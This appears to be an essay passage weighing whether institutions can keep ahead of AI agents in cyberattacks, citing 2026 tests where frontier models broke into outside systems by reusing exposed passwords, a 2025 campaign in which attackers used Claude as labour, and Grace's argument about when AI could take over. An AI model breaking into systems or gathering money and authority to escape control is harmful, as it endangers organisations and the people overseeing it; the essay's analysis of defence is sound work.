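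In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real outside systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. These cases show that some real systems are easy to enter, but they don't show how agents perform against defenders who are actively looking for them.

The result also suggests that institutions may be too slow to measure the threat, since a test that takes five months to build may be out of date when it is first used. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold out for much longer, but the first models to succeed did so the first time AISI tested them on it.

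### Institutions have AI too

All these attacks targeted organizations with much greater resources than one AI system has. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that such resources matter more than intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from what earlier people discovered and from a society that lets him use it.

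An AI system can read much of what people have discovered, but it can't use society's resources unless people let it. Its power would depend on whether it could own property, earn money, hold a position or gain people's trust. If its owners keep the income from its work, it doesn't get richer, however well it works. If people can't verify its goals, they might also prefer a person or a slightly less capable system for important jobs.

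Grace was writing about AI systems somewhat more capable than the most capable people, so her argument should apply even more strongly to systems with human-level judgment. She also thinks AI systems should be compared with people who have the latest AI tools. An AI artist would work much faster than a person in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a person with the image generators of late 2022. If institutions keep getting new tools, an attacker's agents may never have an overwhelming lead.

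But parts of Grace's case, like parts of Barak and Edelman's, support the substitution argument, since a large population of AI systems might also become powerful by sharing knowledge. She guesses that AI systems would easily be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. She also thinks the total amount of AI thinking matters, because a group of systems only slightly more capable in total than the mathematician John von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but one as capable as a million human civilizations probably could.

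She also allows that, even when people have good tools, AI agents might keep a substantial advantage in rapid interactions with people and in strategic situations that change quickly. Getting out a calculator hardly delays a large financial decision, but such delays add up when someone has to make hundreds of small decisions. A cyberattack requires rapid decisions of this kind, unlike a slow legal dispute.

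One reader of Grace's essay objected that two AI systems working together would beat a person working with one, because the systems communicate faster and the person would only slow them down. This is plausible when both sides have the same resources and permissions. But the person may have authority that a faster AI partner can't replace, such as the power to sign a contract, get a court order or unplug the machine.

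The 2025 campaign doesn't test this part of the argument well, because the attackers were also an institution. If Anthropic identified them correctly, they had a state's money and protection, and foreign courts could do little to them. Claude supplied the labor, so the campaign shows much more about what an institution can gain from AI agents than about how agents would do without human sponsors.

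### Can human groups stay ahead?

In the comments on *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, one person thought that using AI to keep human groups ahead might be the most obvious solution. The post's author had little hope for this because of strategy-stealing, meaning that one side can usually copy whatever method helps the other.

Another commenter expected AI strategists to have only a limited advantage at first, because people would use many other AI tools against them. The commenter agreed, though, that an AI system with $10 billion and better strategy than people could do "a fair bit of damage".

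Strategy-stealing also has limits. An AI system can copy a company's planning methods but not its money, legal rights or security guards, which it would have to steal or persuade someone to hand over. Similarly, institutions can copy an attacker's software more easily than they can acquire its freedom to act without permission.

Institutions are already adapting by equipping themselves with AI, though buying a tool is only the first step. A British government case study, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, describes tests of advanced models for defending public networks, and the NCSC is building a system of AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. OpenAI is spending $1 billion over six months on subsidized tools and training for organizations such as water utilities, local governments and community banks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn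 behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*.

### Waiting for approval

Defenders still have to decide what they will let the tools do. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks this gives attackers an advantage, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Attackers can clearly tell when they have succeeded, but defenders often can't tell whether an action prevented anything. Defenders also work on systems that people are using, so a faulty update can shut down a business as thoroughly as an attack would. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

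Attackers in the 2025 campaign also waited for human approval, but it took only minutes. They could decide quickly because they had little to lose if a break-in failed, while a defender's mistake might stop a hospital from working. Defenders can look for flaws as freely as attackers can, so most of their delay comes from fixing what they find. A team that can safely test and install 20 fixes a day needs 50 days to install 1,000, however quickly AI finds the flaws.

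Even finding flaws can require considerable human work. When AISI used AI to look for mistakes in the setup of its own cloud systems, the methods that took more human effort gave clearer and more useful results. The exercise was short, and newer models may need less help.

Institutions could save time by making some decisions before an attack, as the store in the earlier example did for thefts. A company could allow an AI system to disconnect a single suspicious laptop without asking, since someone can reconnect it a few minutes later. The NCSC has published a framework for judging which actions are safe to automate, using criteria such as how much an action affects and whether people can reverse it. Chismon warns that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defense safe enough to rely on. Until someone does, a person will still have to decide whether to disconnect a whole hospital, and an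 attack at night may advance while that person is asleep.
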